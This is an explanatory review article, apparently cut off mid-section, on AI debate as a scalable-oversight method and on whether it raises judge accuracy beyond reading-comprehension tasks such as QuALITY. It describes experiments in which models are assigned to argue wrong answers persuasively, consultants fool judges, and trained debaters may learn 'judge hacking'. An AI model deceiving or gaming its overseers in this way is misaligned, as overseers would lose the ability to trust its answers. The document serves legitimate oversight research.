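# Whether AI debate helps judges on tasks other than reading comprehension

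## What debate is and how its benefit is measured

In AI safety, debate is a procedure for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue against each other and a judge decides which is right. The judge is a person, or a model weaker than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems whose answers people cannot check themselves. Researchers have since tried debate with human and AI debaters, mostly on questions whose correct answers they already know. They measure judge accuracy, which is the share of these questions the judge gets right.

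"Debate" has a second meaning in machine learning. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) and its successors, several copies of a model discuss a question and then converge or vote on an answer. There is no judge to convince, so the papers' results are not evidence about debate in the sense used here.

### Why a judge needs help

Developers train language models in part through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score the model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This method depends on raters recognising good outputs. Often they can, even when they could not have produced the output themselves. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. But an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training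 Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, mention a graduate-level physics problem, a long literature review, and a race condition in code (a bug that appears only when parts of a program run in a certain order). *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) adds the full output of an autonomous AI agent, which even an expert would struggle to assess directly.

If raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) starts from this worry. The general problem is called scalable oversight.

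Debate adds a second, equally able system that wins by finding the flaw in the first system's answer and showing it to the judge. The judge only has to recognise the flaw once it is pointed out. The 2018 paper illustrates this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice takes the lead by replying that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, but Bob regains it by pointing out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge follows a single line of argument, in which a debater who wants to win picks the most damaging point available at each step. The judge never surveys everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches, the temperatures in February or the existence of Hawaii.

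The case for debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues proved results about an idealised version of debate, but said whether the claim holds for real judges and tasks is an empirical question.

### One debate, step by step

Arnesen and colleagues' paper includes a debate about a short story that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. The question is why the family in the story is travelling together. One answer is that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other is that they see a chance to make money. One of these is correct, and the other is the wrong option that human annotators marked as the most tempting. The experimenters assign one answer to each of two copies of the same model.

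In the first round, both debaters write an opening speech without seeing the other's. The missionary side quotes Reba, a member of the family, who looks forward to a good-sized community and as many babies as they want. The money side quotes Grampa, who says he made a hundred million dollars and that his relatives are hanging around to inherit it. In the second round, each debater reads and attacks the other's opening. The missionary side says Grampa was airing a personal grievance, and the money side says Reba was only talking about having children. The judge then reads all four speeches, picks a winner, and states a confidence between 50% and 100%. The experimenters then compare the verdict with the answer key.

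The details differ from one laboratory to the next. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, run three rounds with at most 150 words per speech, and show the model judge each debate twice with the order of the debaters swapped, because model judges tend to favour a position on the page. Michael and colleagues used human debaters and let the human judge decide when to stop. Their judge begins by writing down how likely each answer seems, and at the end receives the score

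log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once on 50% scores −1. One who reaches 90% on the correct answer after three extra rounds scores about −0.30. The small charge per round is there for a reason: in an unlimited debate the debaters could end up quoting the whole story, and the judge would no longer be a non-expert.

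In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, debaters pick their own answers, may both pick the same one, and don't have to lie. Experimenters instead assign sides so that every debate has one advocate for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues also assigned sides in their first experiment. They reasoned that if the honest player beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well would learn to be honest.

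Other formats keep some of the original freedom to choose what to argue. In the "open debate" format of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), one debater defends the answer it would have given and the other takes the opposite side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge then decides whether it is correct.

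### The conditions that debate has to beat

Debate's benefit is hard to measure because nobody can mark answers to the questions that matter. The usual workaround is "sandwiching", described in *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024). Researchers give a non-expert judge questions that experts can answer, then measure how close the judge comes to expert performance with AI help. The judge's accuracy must then be compared with a baseline.

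The simplest comparison is direct answering, where the judge sees only the question and the possible answers. This measures what the judge already knew. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that the material may have been in a model judge's training data, and a human judge may already know the answer. They measure this prior knowledge without a separate group by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

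When experimenters have hidden a text from the judge, they can also test direct answering with the text, in which the judge reads it and answers alone. This gives an approximate ceiling, because the judge sees all the evidence instead of the few lines the debaters chose to quote.

Consultancy is the baseline that Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. A single model, the consultant, defends one of the two answers, which is the wrong one half the time. In most versions the judge may ask it questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limit so that the judge would read as much per round as in a debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a person faces a single expert that may be misleading and cannot check what it says. The even split between right and wrong answers gives the judge the same 50/50 starting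 point as a debate. If the consultant were right nine times in ten, a judge could score 90% by always agreeing with it, without providing any supervision.

Arnesen and colleagues added a variant called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate has seen the other's. If debate does better than double consultancy, the gain comes from rebuttal and not merely from reading both cases.

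In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would choose. Kenton and colleagues obtained this condition by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. Elasky and colleagues let the model produce a solution and then defend it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy. The open version is surely the closer match, since an ordinary AI assistant isn't randomly assigned an answer to defend.

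### Why ordinary consultancy is easy to beat

Take a judge who believes the consultant 90% of the time, whatever it says. When the consultant has the correct answer, the judge is right 90% of the time. When it has the wrong answer, the judge is right 10% of the time. Each case makes up half of the trials, so the judge's accuracy is

½ × 90% + ½ × 10% = 50%,

which is what a coin would score. The 90% plays no part in the result. Let the judge accept correct consultants with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. Accuracy is then ½ + (t − f)/2, so it depends only on how much more often the judge accepts the truth than the falsehood.

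A judge's credulity does limit its accuracy, though. A judge that sides with the consultant in 90% of all trials must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers, even if it accepts every correct one, so it cannot score above 60%. Michael put the agreement rate of the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' consultancies at about 90%. Arnesen and colleagues measured 72% for an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge, which by the same arithmetic limits it to 78%, and they retrained the judge partly for this reason. When Khan and colleagues fit a line relating consultants' success to judge accuracy, they include the extreme case of a consultant that always wins by adding a point at 50% accuracy.

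Credulity does not hurt a judge in this way in a debate, because a judge that tends to believe whatever it reads is given two incompatible claims and has to choose between them on some other basis. Part of debate's advantage over consultancy may therefore come from offsetting this tendency rather than from the quality of the arguments.

In open consultancy the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so a judge that usually agrees with it can score well if the consultant is usually right. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the model chose the correct answer on 84% of the text-only questions in which nothing was hidden from the judge. Our judge, which agrees with the consultant 90% of the time, would score 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1, or about 77%, on these questions. The higher score comes from the consultant's accuracy, and the judge still accepts 90% of the consultant's mistakes, which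 are the errors supervision is meant to catch. Kenton and colleagues therefore also report the judge's accuracy separately for questions where the model chose correctly and where it chose incorrectly. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 instead of accuracy. This measure averages two scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each score combines the share of those solutions that the judge identifies with the share of its calls that are right. A judge that always says "correct" does badly on macro-F1 because it identifies none of the incorrect solutions.

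### Two claims that sound alike

Debate can beat consultancy without beating direct answering, where the judge answers alone. For example, a judge might score 70% alone, 55% after a consultancy and 65% after a debate. Debate then beats consultancy by ten points, but the judge still scores five points lower than when answering alone.

The example is invented but plausible. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat ordinary consultancy on every type of task they tested. Debate also beat direct answering where the judge lacked the text, but results were mixed elsewhere. They say the 50/50 assignment probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Comparing debate with consultancy tests whether a judge who must listen to an untrusted model does better when a second model argues against it. Comparing debate with direct answering tests whether listening to the models helps at all, which seems the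 more basic question for anyone considering debate. Comparing debate with open consultancy tests whether the opponent adds anything once the first model is free to give its honest best answer.

Direct answering can also be too weak a baseline. A judge who has not read the story is close to guessing, so almost any genuine quotation will help. The demanding comparison in those experiments is with a judge who has the text.

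### Information gaps and capability gaps

In 2018 no system was better than people at arguing in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge as a stand-in for superior ability. In their experiment, two AI players see a picture of a handwritten digit and claim different digits. The judge, a small image classifier, sees only six pixels, which the players take turns revealing. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. When the players chose the pixels in a debate, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The debate about the travelling family also has this kind of information gap, in which the debaters have material that the judge lacks.

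With a capability gap, the debaters and the judge see the same material, but the debaters are better at the task. Elasky and colleagues use ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 62.5% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash solves 12.5%. Pro debates and Flash judges, and Flash can see both the puzzle and the proposed solution.

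Debate has to close the two gaps in different ways. A judge without the story needs a debater to supply the right passage, which the judge can then read as well as anyone. Gemini 3 Flash already has every fact it needs, but it needs a debater to point out a mistake that it missed and can still confirm. Khan and colleagues list as a limitation that their strong and weak models differed only in access to information. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asks along which dimension the debaters know more, and adds that for reasoning, or for wiring a house, it may not be the dimension in the reading experiments.

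Capability gaps are harder to set up and measure than information gaps. Carro and colleagues pair a strong debater, Claude Opus 4.5, with judges that rank lower on public leaderboards, and concede that these rankings are a limited measure. Some experiments combine the two gaps, as when Kenton and colleagues hid a text from a judge that was also the weaker model.

### Reaching a verdict and training a debater

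Debate was originally proposed as a training method. Two copies of a system debate many times, a judge picks the winner of each debate, and training reinforces the winner's behaviour. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate. The hope is that a system trained against an able opponent will give answers that would withstand such an opponent's criticism.

Most experiments have been more modest. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues prompted existing models to debate and scored the judges' verdicts, without training on the outcome. To imitate the pressure of training, they used best-of-N sampling, in which a model drafts several arguments and the same or another model picks the most persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters, using the judge's confidence as the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports training a generator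 against a critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the fixed judge, and measures whether the generator's answers become more accurate.

A good result in the first kind of experiment does not guarantee one in the second. Suppose a judge decides 85% of debates correctly when the debaters are models that have never been rewarded for winning. Some of its errors may come from a type of bad argument that reliably fools it. Prompted debaters will use that argument occasionally, but training rewards them each time it works, so they will use it more often and the judge's accuracy will fall. Researchers call this judge hacking. Training can also raise accuracy, if it improves the honest side's rebuttals faster than the dishonest side's tricks. A test with fixed debaters cannot show which will happen.

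## The results on QuALITY, a reading test with the text hidden from the judge

Most of the early evidence for debate comes from QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. Judges who cannot see the story answer more questions about it correctly after a debate than they do alone or after a consultancy. They also tend to do better when the debaters are more persuasive. People who expect debate to help with mathematics, code or science expect both findings to hold there too. Even on QuALITY, the first experiments found no benefit, and positive results came only after researchers hid the story from the judge.

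### The test

QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!") is a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Debate researchers mostly use its science-fiction stories, which are about 5,000 words long and come from Project Gutenberg. The question writers read a whole story and wrote four options for each question. Other readers then tried the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the story. For debates, researchers generally keep the questions that every unhurried reader got right and most hurried readers got wrong. They also cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the wrong one that readers found most tempting.

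In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The judge then learns about the story only from the debaters, who can support their claims with quotations. In the version that Khan and colleagues used, a program compares each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labels it verified or unverified. The experimenters tell the judge to trust only verified quotations. A dishonest debater can still quote selectively, but it can't pass off an invented quotation as verified. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, the debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to notice. Michael and colleagues calculated that the quotations in an average debate between humans revealed only 3.5% of the story.

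Khan and colleagues also recommend QuALITY because models concede less often when debating its questions. Developers train chat models to be honest, and a model told to defend a wrong answer often concedes. This raises the judge's accuracy but is not evidence about whether debate helps. A long story usually contains some passage that makes the tempting wrong answer look right, which gives the model something to argue with. On datasets such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Khan and colleagues could not stop the concessions by changing the prompt. Researchers settled on QuALITY partly because both sides are easy to argue, which affects how far the results generalise.

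### Judges who could look at the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used people as both debaters and judges. They hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three short extracts from the story as support. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, during which they could scroll through the whole story.

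The judges worked under three conditions: the story alone, the story with extracts for both answers, and the story with the extracts and the arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong option had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts added, and 71.7% with the arguments added as well. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain why the arguments didn't help, because pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they had stopped using the arguments or never used them, often because they found them misleading.

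The arguments may not have helped because the writers hadn't seen the other side's case and so couldn't rebut it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by having writers add counter-arguments. They also picked the better half of a pool of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgment, again with access to the story. Judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly when they saw only the story and the extracts, 72.8% when they also read the opening arguments, and 72.2% once they had read the counter-arguments too. The differences were not statistically significant. When the experimenters gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the arguments again made no reliable difference.

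These results are narrower than the two titles suggest. Judges in the comparison condition already had extracts chosen by advocates for both answers, and finding such extracts is a large part of what debaters do on this task. The experiments tested whether written argument helps a reader who has the best evidence from each side and can also search the story. They did not test whether debate helps a judge who doesn't have the story.

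### Taking the story away

Michael and colleagues ran that test, although they compared debate with consultancy instead of direct answering. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a judge who stops immediately at 50% gets −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so they did worse in the average consultancy than if they had stopped immediately.

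The ten-point difference in accuracy is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not perfectly controlled. Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, and the mix of participants changed over those months.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 argued instead of humans. Human judges scored 78% after AI debates and 80% after AI consultancies, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It gave less than half as much new quoted material per round as the humans did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was even worse at deceiving judges, who reached the right answer in 87% of the consultancies in which it defended the wrong one, but in only 74% of those in which it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended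 a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore depends on how well the consultant deceives, and in 2023 GPT-4 did not deceive well enough for adding an opponent to make judges more accurate.

### Persuasiveness and the rising curve

If weak debaters were the problem, the obvious next step was to make them more persuasive and see whether judges became more accurate. This required a measure of persuasiveness, and researchers borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Each debater gets a number, and the difference between two debaters' numbers predicts how often one beats the other:

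P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)),

where E_A and E_B are the ratings of A and B. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The researchers hold many debates, count how often the judge sides with each debater, and choose the ratings that best fit those counts. Every debater argues both sides of each question, so nobody gains from being handed the easier answer. The calculation uses only the judge's verdicts and needs no answer key.

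Anthropic (2023) published a progress update by Ansh Radhakrishnan on the first attempt to train debaters on QuALITY. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one speech without seeing the other's. They were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on how strongly a model judge favoured their side, while the judge learned from the correct answers to the training questions. Training made the debaters more persuasive, as measured by their Elo ratings. The judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions also rose, from 73.1% to 77.7%, as its own training progressed. But for any given version of the judge, accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' ratings, so the improvement seems to have come from a better judge rather than better debaters. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers already scored about 67%.

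Khan and colleagues got clearer results without training the debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo and, for each speech, kept the most persuasive of 16 drafts. A GPT-4-Turbo judge scored 48% when answering alone, 54% after a consultancy and 76% after a debate. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88%. This time, AI debate beat both direct answering and consultancy with both kinds of judge. The 28-point gain for humans between direct answering and debate is approximate, because nobody could judge the same story twice and so the two scores come from different sets of questions (24 for direct answering and 47 for debate). The model judge's score after a consultancy was low largely because it tended to believe the consultant.

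Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters in a tournament to see how judges' accuracy changes with debaters' persuasiveness. The debaters were versions of four language models, with different amounts of selection and revision applied to their speeches. The ratings below are averages over three model judges, with plain Claude 2.1 set to zero. GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 drafts reached 141, which means it is expected to beat plain Claude 2.1 in 69% of debates. GPT-3.5-Turbo, also with the best of 16, was at −60.

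They then used the answer key to give each debater two ratings, one for when it defended correct answers and one for when it defended wrong ones. The gap between the two measures the advantage of arguing for the truth. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the two sides differ only by this gap, so the Elo formula can convert it into judge accuracy. No gap means 50%, and a gap of 200 points means 76%. Persuasiveness can therefore raise accuracy only if it helps the honest side more, and Khan and colleagues found that it did. More persuasive debaters had a larger gap, and when each debater argued against its own copy on 400 new questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive ones. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate.

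The rising curve was encouraging for debate as a training method, which rewards debaters for winning rather than for being right. If winning debaters also lead judges to the truth, then rewarding wins promotes accurate judgments without an answer key. The curve also suggested that debate would work better as models improved, whereas the consultancy results suggested that consultancy would work worse.

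Khan and colleagues call this only weak evidence about what the best possible debaters would do. The slope may also partly reflect how well debaters can find the right passage, because the choice of language model affected the ratings most, and a stronger model presumably understands the story better as well as arguing better. Arnesen and colleagues describe the trend as ambiguous among the strongest debaters. The link between skill and accuracy was also weaker when a model other than the judge selected the drafts. Human judges were less accurate with two lower-rated debaters than with any version of GPT-4, which fits the curve. But their accuracy was about the same with both, even though the two debaters' ratings were 139 points apart, so people and models evidently differ in what persuades them.

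### What training by self-play added

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training debaters to win makes judges more accurate. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to imitate transcripts of earlier debates, then had it debate copies of itself. At each turn, the program sampled two alternative speeches, played out the rest of the debate from both, and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo already fine-tuned on human verdicts. They kept it unchanged while the debaters trained, so any gain had to come from the debaters.

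During training, the debater's estimated win rate against its other saved versions rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant the same way made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant quoted less. A separate, untrained judge ranked the debaters in nearly the same order as the trained judge, which suggests that the debaters had learned generally convincing arguments and not just the quirks of one judge.

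Hearing a case for both answers accounts for seven of the nine percentage points by which debate beat ordinary consultancy. Averaged over the stages of training, judges were 68% accurate after ordinary consultancy and 77% accurate after debate. Accuracy was 72% when the experimenters ran a separate consultancy for each answer and averaged the judge's confidence, and 75% in double consultancy, which presents both cases without rebuttal. Rebuttal accounts for at most the other two points, and debates with one speech per side, which allowed no rebuttal, produced equally accurate verdicts.

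On QuALITY, the opponent seems to help mainly by finding evidence for the other answer, whereas the original argument for debate relied on the opponent exposing flaws that the judge would have missed. Success on QuALITY is therefore a poor guide to whether debate will help a judge who already has all the evidence and needs someone to point out a mistake in the reasoning.

### Different results from the same dataset

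Michael and colleagues found that human judges were 78% accurate with GPT-4 debaters, and that debate had no advantage over consultancy. Khan and colleagues ran their first pilot a few months later, also with human judges, the 32,000-token version of GPT-4 and no selection among drafts. In their experiments with GPT-4 models, human judges were 86% to 92% accurate in debates where they did not intervene, and debate beat consultancy in every comparison. The language model was nominally the same, so the difference must come from the prompts, the judges, the format or the choice of questions. Michael and colleagues had suggested that they might not have worked hard enough on the prompt.

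The judge's accuracy depends heavily on access to quotations. Khan and colleagues tried debates with arguments only, with quotations only, and with both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments only, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. It was highest with quotations only, well above the usual format that has both. Two years earlier, Parrish and colleagues had similarly found that human readers were helped by extracts from the story but not by the arguments accompanying them. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they are more natural for human judges. The judge must also pay attention to the labels showing which quotations are verified. Under early prompts, the model judge gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones, and Khan and colleagues had to rewrite its instructions before it discounted fakes.

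More rounds of debate do not reliably make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues tried up to six, and the accuracy of a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge fell markedly after the second, while GPT-4-Turbo's did not change much. They chose three rounds because the debaters needed that many to attack and reply, not because accuracy was higher. More rounds may help human judges. In a third of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before the other debater could respond.

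Improving the judge can raise accuracy as much as improving the debaters. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few example debates with their correct answers raised its accuracy by about 6 points, and taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts raised it by 4. Both gains are at least as large as the one Arnesen and colleagues got by training the debater. Pooling the verdicts of several human judges, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to 95–98%.

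A failure on another kind of task may therefore have little to do with the subject matter. Khan and colleagues saw no benefit on most of the other datasets they tried, and Kenton and colleagues had mixed results outside reading comprehension. But a gullible judge, unskilled debaters or claims that nobody can check would probably have made debate fail on QuALITY too. With so many settings to adjust, though, one could explain away any failure this way. The explanation is most convincing where researchers can identify the setting at fault and show that changing it restores the benefit.

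### How far debate falls short of reading the story

The table compares debate with the ceiling set by a judge who has the story. The last column is the gain from debate divided by the gain from reading the story.

| Experiment | Without debate | After debate | With the story | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | 48% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 62% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 88% | 89% to 100% | 70% to 97% |
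| Michael and colleagues, human judges and debaters | about 50% | 84% | about 92.5% | 80% |

Only the model judge's ceiling, 92.5%, was measured directly on that judge. For human judges, Khan and colleagues used the 89% that unhurried readers had scored on the hard questions. But they kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so the real ceiling is probably higher and the share of the gap closed is probably lower than 97%. Michael and colleagues estimated their ceiling by asking debaters after each debate whether they agreed with the official answer. Their estimate matches the model judge's score by coincidence.

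On these figures, debate closes most of the gap for human judges but leaves a strong model judge about 17 points short. Better debating could close some of the remaining gap. Khan and colleagues read every debate that their human judges got wrong, and in 67% of them the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. But a more skilful debater might not have won the 26% in which the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotations, or the 14% in which it depended on large inferences beyond the text.

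## The view that debate helps when the judge lacks the evidence

On QuALITY, the debaters help the judge mainly by quoting a story that the judge cannot read. The simplest explanation of the good results is therefore that debate gives the judge evidence. Each debater searches the text for passages that favour its answer, and together they show the judge much of what matters. If debate helps only in this way, it should stop helping once the judge can see everything the debaters see.

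The previous section reported how much debate closed the gap between a judge without the story and a judge who has it. A judge who can see the whole mathematics problem already has all the evidence, so there is no gap to close, and two speeches, one of them defending a wrong answer, can only distract. Anyone who holds the strong form of this view should therefore expect debate to produce a gain of zero or less on any task where nothing is hidden from the judge.

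This view contradicts the original proposal, in which debate can help a judge who has the evidence but lacks skill. Irving and colleagues give the example of the board game Go, where both sides and the judge see the same board. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than people, is good. But if a second copy replies with a countermove and the two play to the end, the novice only has to know the rules and count the score.

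The disagreement matters because the systems people most want to supervise will differ from them in more than what they have read. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, and expect oversight to get harder as that gap widens. They say that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, has an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any person's. A biologist given the same input as AlphaFold would still lack that understanding.

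Debate would still be useful even if this view were right. Irving and colleagues point out that a question may come with more material than a person can take in, such as a ten-billion-pixel image or the whole internet, and that an answer may be a hundred-page report. The judge has access to this material but cannot get through it all, and debaters who pick out the decisive part would help as they do on QuALITY.

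### A judge who sees a few pixels

The image experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018 is the purest example of debate supplying a judge with evidence. Two players, one of them defending a false answer, took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw nothing else. Irving and colleagues had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels from the pen stroke. They ran the game with four pixels as well as with the six mentioned earlier.

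The players are search programs that were not trained to argue. Before each move, a player tries out 10,000 continuations and checks how the judge would respond to them. The experiment therefore approximates the best possible play by both sides with this judge.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar not tied to one digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
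| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, where the judge only compares the two digits that the players have named. In the middle column, the judge picks from all ten digits, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one. This is a closer match to the first column, where the judge also picks from ten. Between the first and middle columns, debate adds 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. The rest of the headline gain comes from holding the liar to a single digit. Irving and colleagues consider that rule closer to what they mean by debate, since a debater in their proposal states an answer at the start and has to defend it.

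The liar succeeds mostly with two digits, easily persuading the judge that a 5 is an 8 or that a 4 is a 9. The players may reveal only pixels that belong to the pen stroke, so the honest player cannot point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink. Irving and colleagues think this rule probably explains the pattern. So the honest player tends to lose when the rules stop it from showing decisive evidence, as one would expect if debate works by showing the judge evidence.

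A player can mislead the judge by choosing which pixels to reveal, but cannot fake a pixel. Irving and colleagues treat this inability to fake evidence as a requirement. Two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever uncovers the coin. On QuALITY, a program checks quotations so that the judge can tell real ones from fake ones. The view therefore needs a second condition. Besides lacking some evidence, the judge must be able to trust that evidence once a debater shows it.

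Irving and colleagues used extra information only as a stand-in for superior skill, not to test whether debate needs hidden evidence. Their experiment shows that debate can work when the debaters know more than the judge, but leaves open whether it works when their only advantage is better reasoning.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the broadest attempt to answer that question. They drew 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced every question to two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study took about five million model calls.

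In three of the nine tasks, the debaters have a text that the judge cannot see. The first task uses QuALITY. The second uses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third uses GPQA, a collection of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and gives the debaters an expert's explanation of the answer. As in earlier work, a program marks which of the debaters' quotations are genuine.

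In five tasks everyone sees the same text:

- MMLU has exam questions from many school and university subjects.
- TruthfulQA has questions chosen because models tend to repeat popular falsehoods in reply.
- PrOntoQA asks which of two chains of logical reasoning is valid. The wrong chain is the right one with statements negated, so that "is" becomes "is not".
- GSM8KQA takes grade-school mathematics problems and offers two short computer programs as answers, only one of which computes the right number.
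- GPQA appears again, this time without the expert's explanation.

The ninth task, MMMU, has university-level questions that combine text and images. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it was the only judge, and it received the same images as the debaters.

Each debate had three rounds. Both sides wrote at the same time, using at most 150 words per turn. For every turn, the debater model wrote four drafts and picked the one it rated most persuasive. The table compares how judges did after a debate with how they did alone, without the hidden text if there was one. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect, and Kenton and colleagues call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

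| Judge | Text hidden from the judge (3 tasks) | Same text for all (5 tasks) | Same text and images for all (1 task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The left-hand column extends the QuALITY result to other texts and other models. Every judge except the weakest did better after a debate, but all the judges, including the weakest, did best when they read the text and answered alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model uses information better when it gets it directly than through debaters. So the judge should be shown the text whenever possible, and debate should be kept for cases where that isn't possible.

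The middle column is close to what the view predicts. Of the four judges, only GPT-3.5 gained, and its p-value of 0.037 misses the threshold of about 0.0125 that the usual correction for testing four judges would require. Kenton and colleagues set aside the results for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from any arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap between judge and debaters for debate to bridge. The other two judges were the fairest test, and they showed "either small or no benefit".

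Debate beat ordinary consultancy on these tasks, but that result is little evidence for or against the view. If the second adviser only cancels out a misleading first one, the judge is no better off than a judge who answers alone.

An average over five tasks could hide a real gain on one of them or miss a small gain across all five. When a judge is right on 70% of 640 questions, the sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. Kenton and colleagues compared conditions on the same questions, which narrows this somewhat, but a true gain of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment shows only that the gain was small for these models, which doesn't establish the strong form of the view, that the gain is zero.

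### The same science questions with and without a source

Tasks that hide a text from the judge also differ from the rest in many other ways. A question about a science-fiction story, for example, has little in common with a logic puzzle. Kenton and colleagues included two versions of GPQA partly to allow a direct comparison, which is the closest the study comes to a controlled test.

In both versions the judge starts with a science question and two possible answers, so a judge who answers alone is in the same position in both. In one version the debaters have an expert's explanation of the right answer, which they can quote, while in the other they have only their own knowledge and reasoning.

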